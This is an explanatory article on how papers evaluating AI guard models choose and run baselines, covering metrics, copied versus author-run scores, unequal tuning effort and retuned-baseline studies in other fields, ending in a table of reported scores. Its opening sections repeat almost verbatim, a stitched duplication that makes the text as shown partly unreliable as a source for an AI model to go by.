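# How AI safety papers set up the systems they compare themselves with

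## What a baseline is and who sets it up

In machine learning research, a baseline is an existing system or simple method whose score is compared with a new method's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "an experimental control": a weak baseline can make a mediocre method look strong, while a good method can look weak if the baseline is unfair. Papers on AI safety tools rely heavily on baselines because a filter's score on a test set means little by itself. A company that already screens the messages its chatbot receives wants to know whether a new filter beats the one it has. The people who built the new tool usually also decide how the old ones are run.

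Many of these tools are guard models, which are classifiers that label a user's prompt or an AI system's response as safe or unsafe. Companies use them to check what goes into a chatbot, what comes out, or both. The testing firm Artificial Analysis points out in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that checking the output catches cases where an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

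*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential guard, a language model with seven billion parameters that a team at Meta trained to judge whether text violates a safety policy. Each query contains the policy (a list of forbidden content), an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format of the answer. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories that the text violates. A language model assigns a probability to each word before producing it, so the researchers could use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1. Somebody still has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the guard labels an item unsafe.

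A paper that introduces a guard model typically claims that the model beats earlier ones. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) claims that Google's guard models score 10.8% higher in "AU-PRC" than Llama Guard and 4.3% higher than WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI. Checking such a claim requires four metrics and a results table.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AU-PRC

Suppose a guard reads 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are truly unsafe. The counts here are invented.

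| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P+R), which comes to 0.73. Accuracy would be a poor guide, because a guard that flagged nothing would be right on 900 of the 1,000 items. A guard that flagged everything would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.10, giving an F1 of 0.18.

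A classifier with low precision directly hurts users by blocking safe exchanges. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests whether classifiers can predict from the prompt alone that the whole exchange will be unsafe. Four of them had a precision of only 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of the exchanges they blocked were safe.

If the threshold is raised so that the guard in the table flags only 60 prompts, 55 of them unsafe, precision climbs to 0.92, recall falls to 0.55, and F1 goes from 0.73 to 0.69, even though the model hasn't changed. To avoid depending on a single threshold, researchers plot precision against recall across all thresholds and measure the area under the curve, called the AU-PRC. It depends only on how well the guard ranks unsafe items above safe ones, while F1 also depends on the chosen threshold. *Safety Reconstructed*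 (2026) reports that its guard model, LLaDA-Guard, ranks unsafe examples about as well as the best competitors and has a clearer advantage at a fixed threshold. The AU-PRC can't be measured for a system that returns only a verdict, so Inan and colleagues used precision, recall and F1 to compare Llama Guard with GPT-4 and with Microsoft's Azure moderation service.

The choice of metric can greatly change the gap between two systems. Zeng and colleagues list scores on ToxicChat, a set of real prompts that people sent to a public chatbot. OpenAI's moderation service has an F1 of 0.254 and Llama Guard has 0.616, a gap of 36 points. Their AU-PRC scores are 0.588 and 0.626, less than 4 points apart.

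### What stands behind a results table

The ShieldGemma claim comes from averages over two public test sets, ToxicChat and one that OpenAI released. Llama Guard's AU-PRC is 0.847 on OpenAI's set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, while the ShieldGemma model with nine billion parameters scores 0.907 and 0.782. The difference between the two averages is 0.108, the claimed 10.8% (own calculation). The 4.3% lead over WildGuard is a difference in average F1, because WildGuard returns only verdicts. That lead comes entirely from OpenAI's set, where ShieldGemma scores 0.821 and WildGuard 0.721. On ToxicChat, WildGuard is slightly ahead, 0.708 to 0.694. ShieldGemma's F1 figures are also taken at its best threshold, while WildGuard's verdicts have no threshold to adjust.

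So the arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether the competitors' scores are accurate. Researchers can copy those scores from an earlier paper, run the competing systems themselves, get the scores from the systems' owners, or use an outsider's measurements of all the systems, including their own.

Zeng and colleagues copied the competitors' results on the public sets from earlier papers, which their caption credits. Llama Guard's scores of 0.847 and 0.626 are the ones Inan and colleagues had published for their own model. Meta's team had chosen the prompt and fitted the safety policy to each test set, so its own makers had set Llama Guard up with care. Copied scores don't always come from a system's makers. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) prints average prompt scores for five competitors that equal, to the decimal, the averages of the matching columns in *Qwen3Guard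 Technical Report* (2025) (own calculation). If the scores do come from that report, the 2026 comparison depends on how the makers of another guard model ran those five systems.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) ran the competing systems themselves. When researchers proposing a new method choose a competitor's prompt, settings and scoring in this way, that competitor is an author-configured baseline.

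Researchers usually get an owner's scores for its system from the owner's own paper. For one comparison, *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) switched from F1 to AU-PRC so that it could use the scores R2-Guard's makers had reported. An owner's scores may be too high, since the owner knows the system best and gains if it looks good. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, ran the same 7,232 prompts through every guard it tested and published its instructions, but it did so in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the ranked models.

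Whoever does the running has to settle at least seven things before a score exists.

- Version: "GPT-4" covers several models, and Zeng and colleagues queried one from June 2023 where Rao and colleagues queried one from January 2024.
- Prompt: a general-purpose language model needs written instructions before it will work as a classifier, and the wording affects how well it does.
- Safety policy: some guards expect the user to supply the rules, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives one such competitor the annotation standards behind its own training data.
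- Threshold: *PGuard* (2026) calibrates its own thresholds on held-out data and leaves most competitors at their default settings.
- Reading of outputs: a guard may answer with a third label such as "controversial", or a general model may refuse to answer, and somebody must turn that into safe or unsafe.
- Test data: every test set has its own definition of harm, which is one reason why Llama Guard's AU-PRC is 0.945 on Meta's own prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat.
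- Averaging: Artificial Analysis gives each test set equal weight, while Liu and colleagues weight each by its number of items.

### Why honest authors end up with weak baselines

Authors know their own method best because they have usually worked on it for months and learned which settings break it. Liu and colleagues compared their guard with 22 others on 13 benchmarks, and no team can know 22 other systems that well. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) makes a similar argument about a neighbouring field, the algorithms that train neural networks. Researchers who propose a new algorithm have "total control over the baselines", and can easily give it an advantage even when acting in good faith. For example, they might pick a schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training step) that suits the new algorithm without checking whether it suits the old ones. Less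 careful experiments also take less effort and tend to give more impressive results.

A team whose own method scores badly will look for a bug, but it may not look when a competitor's method scores badly, because that result is welcome. The GuardReasoner results contain a likely case. For the smallest ShieldGemma model, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.069 on ToxicChat and 0.139 on OpenAI's set, while Google reports 0.704 and 0.812. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous requests, the reported F1 of 0.058 means the model caught three (own calculation). Google's figures assume the best threshold, which raises them somewhat. But Liu and colleagues' scores for the next larger ShieldGemma model are within four points of Google's on both shared sets, so a fault in how they ran the small one seems more likely to me than a model that misses 97 dangerous requests in 100.

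## What a baseline is and who sets it up

In machine learning research, a baseline is an existing system or simple method whose score is compared with a new method's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as "an experimental control": a weak baseline can make a mediocre method look strong, and a good method can look weak if the baseline is unfair. Papers on AI safety tools rely heavily on baselines because a filter's score on a test set means little by itself. A company that already screens messages to its chatbot wants to know whether a new filter is better than its current one. The people who built the new tool usually also decide how the baselines are run.

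Many of these tools are guard models, which are classifiers that label a user's prompt or an AI system's response as safe or unsafe. Companies use them to check a chatbot's inputs, its outputs, or both. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, points out that checking outputs catches cases where an innocent-looking request leads to a harmful answer.

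*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and influential design, a language model with seven billion parameters that a team at Meta trained to judge whether messages in a conversation are safe. Each query has four parts: a list of forbidden content (the safety policy), an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation itself, and the format of the answer. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if the text is unsafe, it also lists the categories violated. A language model assigns a probability to each word before producing it, so the researchers could use the probability of "unsafe" as a score between 0 and 1. Somebody still has to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the guard calls an item unsafe.

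Researchers who introduce a new guard model typically claim that it beats earlier ones by some margin. *ShieldGemma* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) claims that Google's guard models improve AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 10.8% over Llama Guard and 4.3% over WildGuard, a guard from the Allen Institute for AI. Checking such a claim takes a few metrics and a results table.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AU-PRC

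Suppose a guard reads 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are truly unsafe (the counts are invented).

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 40 | 860 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P+R), or 0.73. Plain accuracy would be a poor guide, because a guard that flagged nothing would be right 900 times out of 1,000. A guard that flagged everything would raise recall to 1, but its precision would fall to 0.10 and its F1 to 0.18.

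When a classifier has low precision, many of the exchanges it blocks for users are safe. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tests whether classifiers can predict from the prompt alone if the whole exchange will be unsafe. Four of them had a precision of only 0.46 to 0.49, so more than half of the exchanges they blocked were safe.

If the threshold is raised so that the guard in the table flags only 60 prompts, 55 of them unsafe, precision rises to 0.92, recall falls to 0.55, and F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.69, even though the model hasn't changed. To avoid this dependence on the threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, called the AU-PRC. It depends only on how well the guard ranks unsafe items above safe ones, while F1 also depends on the chosen threshold. *Safety Reconstructed*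 (2026) makes this distinction for its guard model, LLaDA-Guard, which ranks unsafe examples about as well as the best competitors and has a clearer advantage at a fixed threshold. The AU-PRC can't be computed for a system that returns only a verdict, so Inan and colleagues used precision, recall and F1 to compare Llama Guard with GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure moderation service.

The choice of metric can greatly change the measured gap between two systems. Zeng and colleagues list scores on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people sent to a public chatbot. OpenAI's moderation service has an F1 of 0.254 and Llama Guard has 0.616, a gap of 36 points. Their AU-PRC scores are 0.588 and 0.626, less than 4 points apart.

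### What stands behind a results table

The ShieldGemma claim is based on averages over two public test sets, ToxicChat and one that OpenAI released. Llama Guard's AU-PRC is 0.847 on OpenAI's set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, while the ShieldGemma model with nine billion parameters has 0.907 and 0.782. The difference between their averages is 0.108, the advertised 10.8% (own calculation). The 4.3% lead over WildGuard is a difference in F1, because WildGuard returns only verdicts. That lead comes entirely from OpenAI's set, where ShieldGemma is ahead by 0.821 to 0.721. On ToxicChat, WildGuard is slightly ahead, 0.708 to 0.694. ShieldGemma's F1 figures are also taken at the best threshold, whereas WildGuard's verdicts have no threshold to adjust.

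The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show whether the competitors' scores are accurate. The authors can copy those scores from an earlier paper or run the competing systems themselves, the competitor's owner can supply them, or an outsider can measure all the systems.

Zeng and colleagues copied their competitors' results on the public test sets from earlier papers, which their caption credits. Llama Guard's scores of 0.847 and 0.626 are the ones that Inan and colleagues at Meta had published for their own model. Inan's team had chosen the prompt and fitted the safety policy to each test set, so Llama Guard's makers had set it up with care. Copied scores don't always come from a system's own makers. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report average prompt scores for five competitors that equal, to the decimal, the averages of the matching columns in *Qwen3Guard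 Technical Report* (2025) (own calculation). If they copied those scores, their comparison depends on how the makers of another guard model ran the five systems.

Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) ran the competing systems themselves in *WildGuard*. A competing system is an author-configured baseline when the researchers proposing a new method choose its prompt, settings and scoring, as they did here.

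Researchers usually take an owner's scores from the owner's own paper. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) switched from F1 to AU-PRC for one comparison so that they could use the scores R2-Guard's makers had reported for their guard. Such scores risk being too high, since the owner knows the system best and gains if it looks good. Artificial Analysis, an outside evaluator, ran the same 7,232 prompts through every guard it tested and published its instructions, but it did so in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the ranked models.

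Whoever does the running has to settle at least seven things before a score exists.

- Version: "GPT-4" covers several models, and Zeng and colleagues queried one from June 2023 where Rao and colleagues queried one from January 2024.
- Prompt: a general-purpose language model needs written instructions before it will work as a classifier, and the wording affects how well it does.
- Safety policy: some guards expect the user to supply the rules, and *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) gives one such competitor the annotation standards behind its own training data.
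- Threshold: *PGuard* (2026) calibrates its own thresholds on held-out data and leaves most competitors at their default settings.
- Reading of outputs: a guard may answer with a third label such as "controversial", or a general model may refuse to answer, and somebody must turn that into safe or unsafe.
- Test data: every test set has its own definition of harm, which is one reason why Llama Guard's AU-PRC is 0.945 on Meta's own prompts and 0.626 on ToxicChat.
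- Averaging: Artificial Analysis gives each test set equal weight, while Liu and colleagues weight each by its number of items.

### Why honest authors end up with weak baselines

Authors know their own method best, because they have usually worked on it for months and know which settings make it fail. Liu and colleagues compared their guard with 22 others on 13 benchmarks, and no team can know 22 other systems that well. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) makes this argument about a neighbouring field, the development of algorithms that train neural networks. Researchers who propose a new algorithm have "total control over the baselines", and even in good faith they can easily give it an advantage. They might pick a schedule for the learning rate (how large a step the training takes each time) that suits the new technique, without checking whether it suits the old ones.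 Careless experiments also take less effort than careful ones and tend to give more impressive results.

A team will look for a bug when its own method scores badly, but may not when a competitor's does, because that result is welcome. The GuardReasoner results contain a likely case. For the smallest ShieldGemma model, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.069 on ToxicChat and 0.139 on OpenAI's set, while Google reports 0.704 and 0.812. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly dangerous requests, Liu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.058, which means the model caught three (own calculation). Google's figures assume the best threshold, which raises them somewhat. But Liu and colleagues' scores for the next larger ShieldGemma model are within four points of Google's on both shared sets, so an error in how they ran the smallest model seems more likely than a guard that misses 97 of 100 dangerous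 requests.

Reviewers also ask a new method to beat the best known result, and hardly anyone earns credit for raising an old method's score. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (2019) contrasts two standard tests for systems that recommend films. Misleading baselines on MovieLens 10M went uncorrected for years. The Netflix Prize, a public contest, produced well-calibrated results, apparently because contestants could climb the leaderboard by improving well-known methods. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) proposes that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted a paper "if the authors had done a worse job". Neglecting the baselines, for example, makes a paper worse but more likely to be accepted, because the new method looks better by comparison.

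It is harder to say how much this distorts published results. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) looks at methods for choosing which input variables a model should use. New methods almost always beat every baseline in their own papers, but they do well less consistently when independent authors test them. Their win rate also falls as a paper includes more datasets or more competitors. Some of this would happen even with perfect baselines, because researchers seldom publish a method that lost. *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (2026) warns that missing or badly tuned baselines can leave a new model's gains "overstated or illusory". A reader can't tell from a high win rate alone whether it comes from weak baselines or from selective publication.

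### The case for author-run baselines

Someone has to run the competing systems on newer tests, because a model's owners publish scores on the tests that exist at its release and rarely add others later. Rao and colleagues built two test sets of their own, for which no competitor had a published score. Without new runs, a comparison table is left with blanks, as in Zeng and colleagues' paper, which has no figures for Llama Guard on Google's own test sets.

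Rao and colleagues also show that authors can set up baselines with some care. They tried various prompts for GPT-4 and kept the one that worked best. Several older guards could judge harm but had not been trained to recognise refusals, so the team added a comparison on harmful prompts only, where those guards had a better chance. They also reported where their own guard, WildGuard, did worse. The guard MD-Judge was better at judging responses on the new test set (an F1 of 76.8 against 75.4, out of 100), and GPT-4 was better at spotting refusals (92.4 against 88.6).

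Running every system afresh also has a scientific advantage over copying published results. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* points out that a new result and an old published one can differ for reasons unrelated to the methods, such as a small mismatch in the set-up. A like-for-like comparison usually requires reproducing the earlier results in the same code, which is slow and laborious.

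Authors can limit their own discretion by running a competitor with the settings its makers recommend. *UniGuard* (2026) does this for decoding settings, which control how a model picks its next word. Authors can also tune in the competitor's favour, as Inan and colleagues did when they tried all six cut-offs on Azure's severity scale and kept the best. Or they can disclose that a comparison favours their own system. Zeng and colleagues concede that one of their comparisons is "less favorable for GPT-4" because they had trained ShieldGemma on data similar to the test. Having an outsider run the comparison removes the authors' stake in the result, but the outsider still has to decide how to set it up. Artificial Analysis found no common standard for testing guard models and had to write its own safety policy for the models that expect one.

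## Unequal tuning effort

Most machine learning methods have settings, called hyperparameters, that somebody has to choose because training doesn't learn them, such as the learning rate. For a guard model, the prompt wording and decision threshold play a similar part. Researchers usually tune these settings by trying several combinations and keeping the one that scores best. The tuning budget is the number of combinations they try, or the computing and staff time they use. If researchers use most of the budget on their own method, it can outscore an equally good baseline for that reason alone.

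### The best of n trials

Let F(x) be the probability that one trial scores x or less, and let f(x) be the probability density of its score. The best of n independent trials scores x or less only if all n do, which has probability F(x)^n. The average best score is therefore the integral of x · n · F(x)^(n−1) · f(x) over all x.

Suppose two guards are equally good, and each one's F1 varies between trials, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single trial has a 2.3% chance of landing more than 2 points above the average. The best of 50 trials has a 68% chance, because the chance that none of the 50 lands that high is about 0.32 (0.977^50). On average, the best of 50 is 2.25 points above a single trial. The table shows what happens when the authors give their own guard 50 trials and the baseline fewer (own calculation).

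| Trials for the baseline | Baseline's average gain from picking the best | Average lead of the authors' guard | Chance that the authors' guard comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 points | 98% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 91% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 83% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.38 | 71% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0 | 50% |

The last column holds for any continuous distribution. If all 51 trials come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the authors' guard, with 50 of them, has a 50 in 51 chance of having the best one. The baseline's first few trials matter most, and giving it ten trials instead of one removes about two thirds of the guard's lead.

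Some published leads are small enough for unequal tuning to matter. WildGuard's lead over ShieldGemma on ToxicChat, for example, is 1.4 points. For unequal tuning to produce a 10-point lead, results would have to vary much more from trial to trial than they do here.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, turned the formula into a way of reporting results. A team that has tried N random combinations can use the share of its scores at or below x in place of F(x), and then estimate the expected best score for any smaller number of trials without running anything new. The researchers tried 50 combinations for each of two classifiers that sort sentences into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression, the simpler method, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and a neural network had the higher expected accuracy with larger budgets, so an author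 could honestly report either as the winner by choosing the budget. After 50 trials, the best scores were 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the neural network.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. The formula amounts to drawing from the N observed scores with replacement, so some draws repeat a score and miss the best one. They also derived an unbiased version.

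Readers can seldom correct for unequal tuning themselves, because most papers leave out the details they would need. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 random papers from a 2018 conference on language processing. About three quarters reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of combinations tried, and 8% reported the ranges searched.

### Luck and better settings

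In the example above, the 50 trials differed only by luck. Real trials also differ because some settings are better than others.

Luck can come from a model's random initial weights, the order of the training data, or the particular items in a small test. Researchers can remove some of it by picking the winning trial on one set of data, the validation set, and then scoring it on a held-out test set that played no part in the choice. Any advantage the winner had because it happened to suit the validation items then disappears. An advantage from lucky initial weights may persist, because that one trained model may really be better than the others. To find out how good the method usually is, researchers have to retrain the model with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices).

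A better setting rightly passes both checks. But the baseline might have improved just as much with a better setting of its own, and testing on new data won't show what it would have scored.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, measured both effects. They compared the LSTM, a standard 1997 design for models that predict the next word of a text, with two newer designs whose inventors had reported better results. An automatic tuner searched the settings of each design, using about 1,500 trials in one case. The score was perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better.

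The team then retrained the winning models with new random seeds. The winners' original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of their reruns. Seeds and other random effects shifted perplexity by roughly 0.4 points on the Penn Treebank, a standard test. If 1,500 trials had differed only by luck, the winner would have scored more than three standard deviations better than average (own calculation). Luck therefore improved the winners' scores by a few tenths of a point.

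Better set-up brought a far larger gain. An LSTM with 24 million parameters reached a perplexity of 58.3, compared with 69.0 for the best earlier plain LSTM of similar size. It also beat the published scores of the two newer designs, 65.4 and 62.4. Retuning helped the first of these designs much less, from 65.4 to 62.2. Melis and colleagues think its inventors had probably tuned it more thoroughly, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". Some of the LSTM's gain came from changes to the model's design. On a third dataset, the LSTM fell slightly short of the best published result, though Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long as the inventors of one rival had.

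Few papers let a reader judge how much of a system's lead is due to chance. In *NIPS*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed 121 supervised learning papers from the 2017 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Only 32% gave confidence intervals for their scores, and none of those explained how the authors had computed them. 3% made a formal statistical comparison with a baseline.

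### Retuned baselines in other fields

The main studies of under-tuned baselines come from fields outside AI safety where many papers had used the same few tests for years. There is also a separate literature on how to decide which of several models is better. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 reproducibility papers, and this question was the main concern of about a fifth of them.

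Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random combinations of settings for each version on each of four image sets, then retrained the best combinations 50 times. No version was clearly best overall, and a weaker version could beat a stronger one if it was tuned with more computation. Rankings also varied between image sets, with WGAN GP scoring best on photographs of faces and worst of the seven on handwritten digits. Repeating the experiments would take about 6.85 years on a single graphics processor, so few authors could check their baselines this way.

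The best-known case is in film recommendation, where *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* reports new runs of matrix factorisation on the MovieLens 10M benchmark. Matrix factorisation is an old method that describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The score is the typical size of the error in predicted ratings, so lower is better.

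Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version of the method, among the worst in the table. The rerun gave 0.7633, which effectively tied the best newer method, at 0.7634, and clearly beat most of the others. When the researchers then added the date of each rating and information about who had watched what, using techniques that were mostly about a decade old, the error fell to 0.7485.

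The same table shows how much set-up can matter. Two of the published baselines are essentially the same method under different names, but their errors are 0.8256 and 0.803. This gap of 0.023 is larger than the 0.018 (own calculation) by which newer methods reduced the error from 2013 to 2017.

A second study of recommender systems looked at methods that produce a ranked list of suggestions. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, found 26 conference papers from 2015 to 2018 that proposed neural networks for this task and could rerun 12. They gave each older, simpler method 50 trials of automatic tuning. Simpler methods beat 11 of the 12 neural networks.

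This time the older methods may have had an advantage. The team retuned them but ran the neural networks, with one exception, using the settings their inventors had reported. Each network was also compared with up to 13 baselines, so some narrow defeats may be due to luck. But the team used the original datasets and procedures, for which the inventors had chosen those settings. Adding a few baselines also shouldn't erase the clear improvements the inventors had claimed.

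*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) compared old and new metric learning methods using the same tuning budget for each. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and most papers in the field proposed new loss functions, the formulas that measure the network's error. They often claimed more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006. Most reported results from models tuned directly on the test set, with no validation set.

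Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for every loss function. They tuned each loss automatically for 50 rounds, using only the training data, then ran it ten times with the best settings. They measured how often the image nearest to a given image was of the same class.

| Test set | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer loss |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB200) | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars (Cars196) | 81.8% | 85.5% |
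| Products (SOP) | 73.1% | 76.2% |

The newer losses are 3 or 4 points better on two of the three sets. Poor settings explain some of the gap between this result and the published claims. One earlier team ran the triplet loss, another method from 2006, with a margin of 1, although the best value is around 0.1. In other papers, the new method ran on a stronger network than its competitors.

### Training algorithms and reasoning models in 2025

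More recent work finds the same two problems. One study found a poorly tuned baseline, and another found gains that were mostly due to chance.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a language model's weights during training. Papers on newer optimizers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual baseline, but many of them ran AdamW with a recipe from the 2020 paper on GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model, enough to account for a claimed twofold speedup.

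They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers by changing one setting at a time. They kept a change if it reduced the model's error by more than a fixed amount, and repeated the process until no change did. To measure the speed-up, they divided the amount of data AdamW needed to reach a given error by the amount the other optimizer had used. No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested, the three they tried were only about 1.1 times as fast. Model size, as well as tuning, may therefore explain some of the gap between these figures and the original claims. But the inventors of Soap were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speed-up of 1.4 times was one of the most accurate.

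Giving every method the same settings can be a form of unequal tuning, even though it looks fair. For example, weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small, works best at about 0.1 for the optimizer AdamW and 0.6 for the optimizer Lion. Using one value for both will put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) examined small models that solve mathematics problems in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Several teams had trained such models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and reported higher scores. A common test was AIME'24, which has 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The researchers ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds, and scores varied by 5 to 15 points. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points, reporting the best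 of five runs raises the reported score by 5.8 points on average (own calculation).

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested models under one procedure with repeated runs, where the original teams had averaged from 1 to 64 runs. The gains of recent methods built on a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell within the range of that model's own scores. Reinforcement learning worked better on a different starting model, and gains from training on worked solutions held up. Repeated measurement alone exposed the weak results. It would also help with small safety tests such as SimpleSafetyTests, where each of the 100 requests changes recall by one percentage point.

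### Would equal budgets have been enough?

In the MovieLens papers, researchers had broadly followed accepted good practice. They searched for good settings, reported standard deviations and used a public dataset with a simple procedure that others could repeat. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* argues that none of this shows whether a method has been set up well. A standard deviation measures how much results vary within one set-up. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the Bayesian method, whose published error turned out to be 0.056 too high. Sharing code doesn't help if it contains the poor set-up, because anyone who runs it will get the same poor result.

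A further rule could be to give every method the same number of trials, which would remove the advantage in the first table if the methods' scores vary equally. If one guard's F1 has a standard deviation of 2 points and the other's has 1, taking the best of 50 trials still favours the more variable guard by 2.25 points (own calculation). Rerunning each winner on new seeds and averaging its scores would remove that advantage too.

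Giving each system the same number of trials can still leave the baseline with poor settings. For the ordinary, non-Bayesian version of matrix factorisation, the MovieLens researchers tried only eight combinations, using four values of one setting and two of another. They still reduced the error to 0.7720, from published figures of 0.8256 and 0.803. They also used larger models, but even a fairly small one reached 0.7756. Earlier researchers could probably have run eight trials too, but the MovieLens researchers knew where to look, because they took their ranges from settings that had worked in the Netflix Prize. A wide search might have found the same values without that experience, so the number of trials still matters, but fifty trials in the wrong range would not have helped.

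Researchers sometimes leave important choices out of the tuning search. The inventors of the optimizer Sophia tuned the learning rate of their AdamW baseline, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. Wen and colleagues shuffled the data properly and found no significant speed-up from Sophia on models below 0.5 billion parameters. Musgrave and colleagues had a similar problem in their own study. They trained every loss function on batches of 32 images, and one, FastAP, did poorly. With batches of 256, it matched the others.

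It is also unclear what counts as an equal budget. In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, the neural network took 39 seconds to train on a graphics card and logistic regression took 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor. Equal time would give logistic regression about 25 times as many trials (own calculation). Popular methods also start with an advantage, since years of use have shown which ranges are worth searching. Dodge and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair, and ask authors to report the budget they used. Equal trials favor methods with fewer settings, but Lucic and colleagues consider this fair because those methods will also be easier for users to tune.

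Even two careful studies can disagree about which optimizer is better. Wen and colleagues found that Muon clearly beat Mars, while Semenov and colleagues found the reverse in a benchmark published at about the same time. Wen and colleagues think the main cause is batch size, the amount of text a model processes per training step. Their own experiments used batches of at least 400,000 tokens (word fragments), and Semenov's most thoroughly tuned ones used 100,000 or fewer, probably because the two teams had different hardware. Semenov's larger experiments used batches closer in size to Wen's, but with lower learning rates carried over from smaller models.

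## Copied scores and scores that do not reproduce

One way to check a baseline's score is to look up the same guard and test set in other papers. The table below compares reported scores for eight systems on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, the two public sets that Google used for ShieldGemma. Two of the columns come from papers that followed GuardReasoner. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) extends that guard to images and comes from a team that includes several people who worked on the original. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes from a separate team, and its guard is faster because it reasons in internal states instead of written text.

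Each cell gives the F1, out of 100, on ToxicChat and then on OpenAI's set.

| System | Rao and colleagues | *ShieldGemma* | *GuardReasoner* | *GuardReasoner-VL* | *REALGUARD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | – | 70.4 / 81.2 | 6.9 / 13.9 | 6.9 / 13.9 | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | – | 69.4 / 82.1 | 67.9 / 78.6 | 67.9 / 78.6 | – |
| Llama Guard | 61.6 / 75.8 | 61.6 / 75.8 | 61.6 / 75.8 | 61.6 / 75.8 | – |
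| Llama Guard 2 | 47.1 / 76.1 | 47.1 / 76.1 | 47.1 / 76.1 | 47.1 / 76.1 | – |
| Llama Guard 3 | – | – | 53.1 / 79.7 | 53.1 / 79.7 | 54.0 / 79.1 |
| WildGuard | 70.8 / 72.1 | 70.8 / 72.1 | 70.8 / 72.1 | 70.8 / 72.1 | 70.7 / 72.5 |
| OpenAI moderation | 25.4 / 79.0 | 25.4 / 79.0 | 25.4 / 79.0 | 25.4 / 79.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | 68.3 / 70.5 | 68.3 / 70.5 | 69.8 / 81.4 | – | – |

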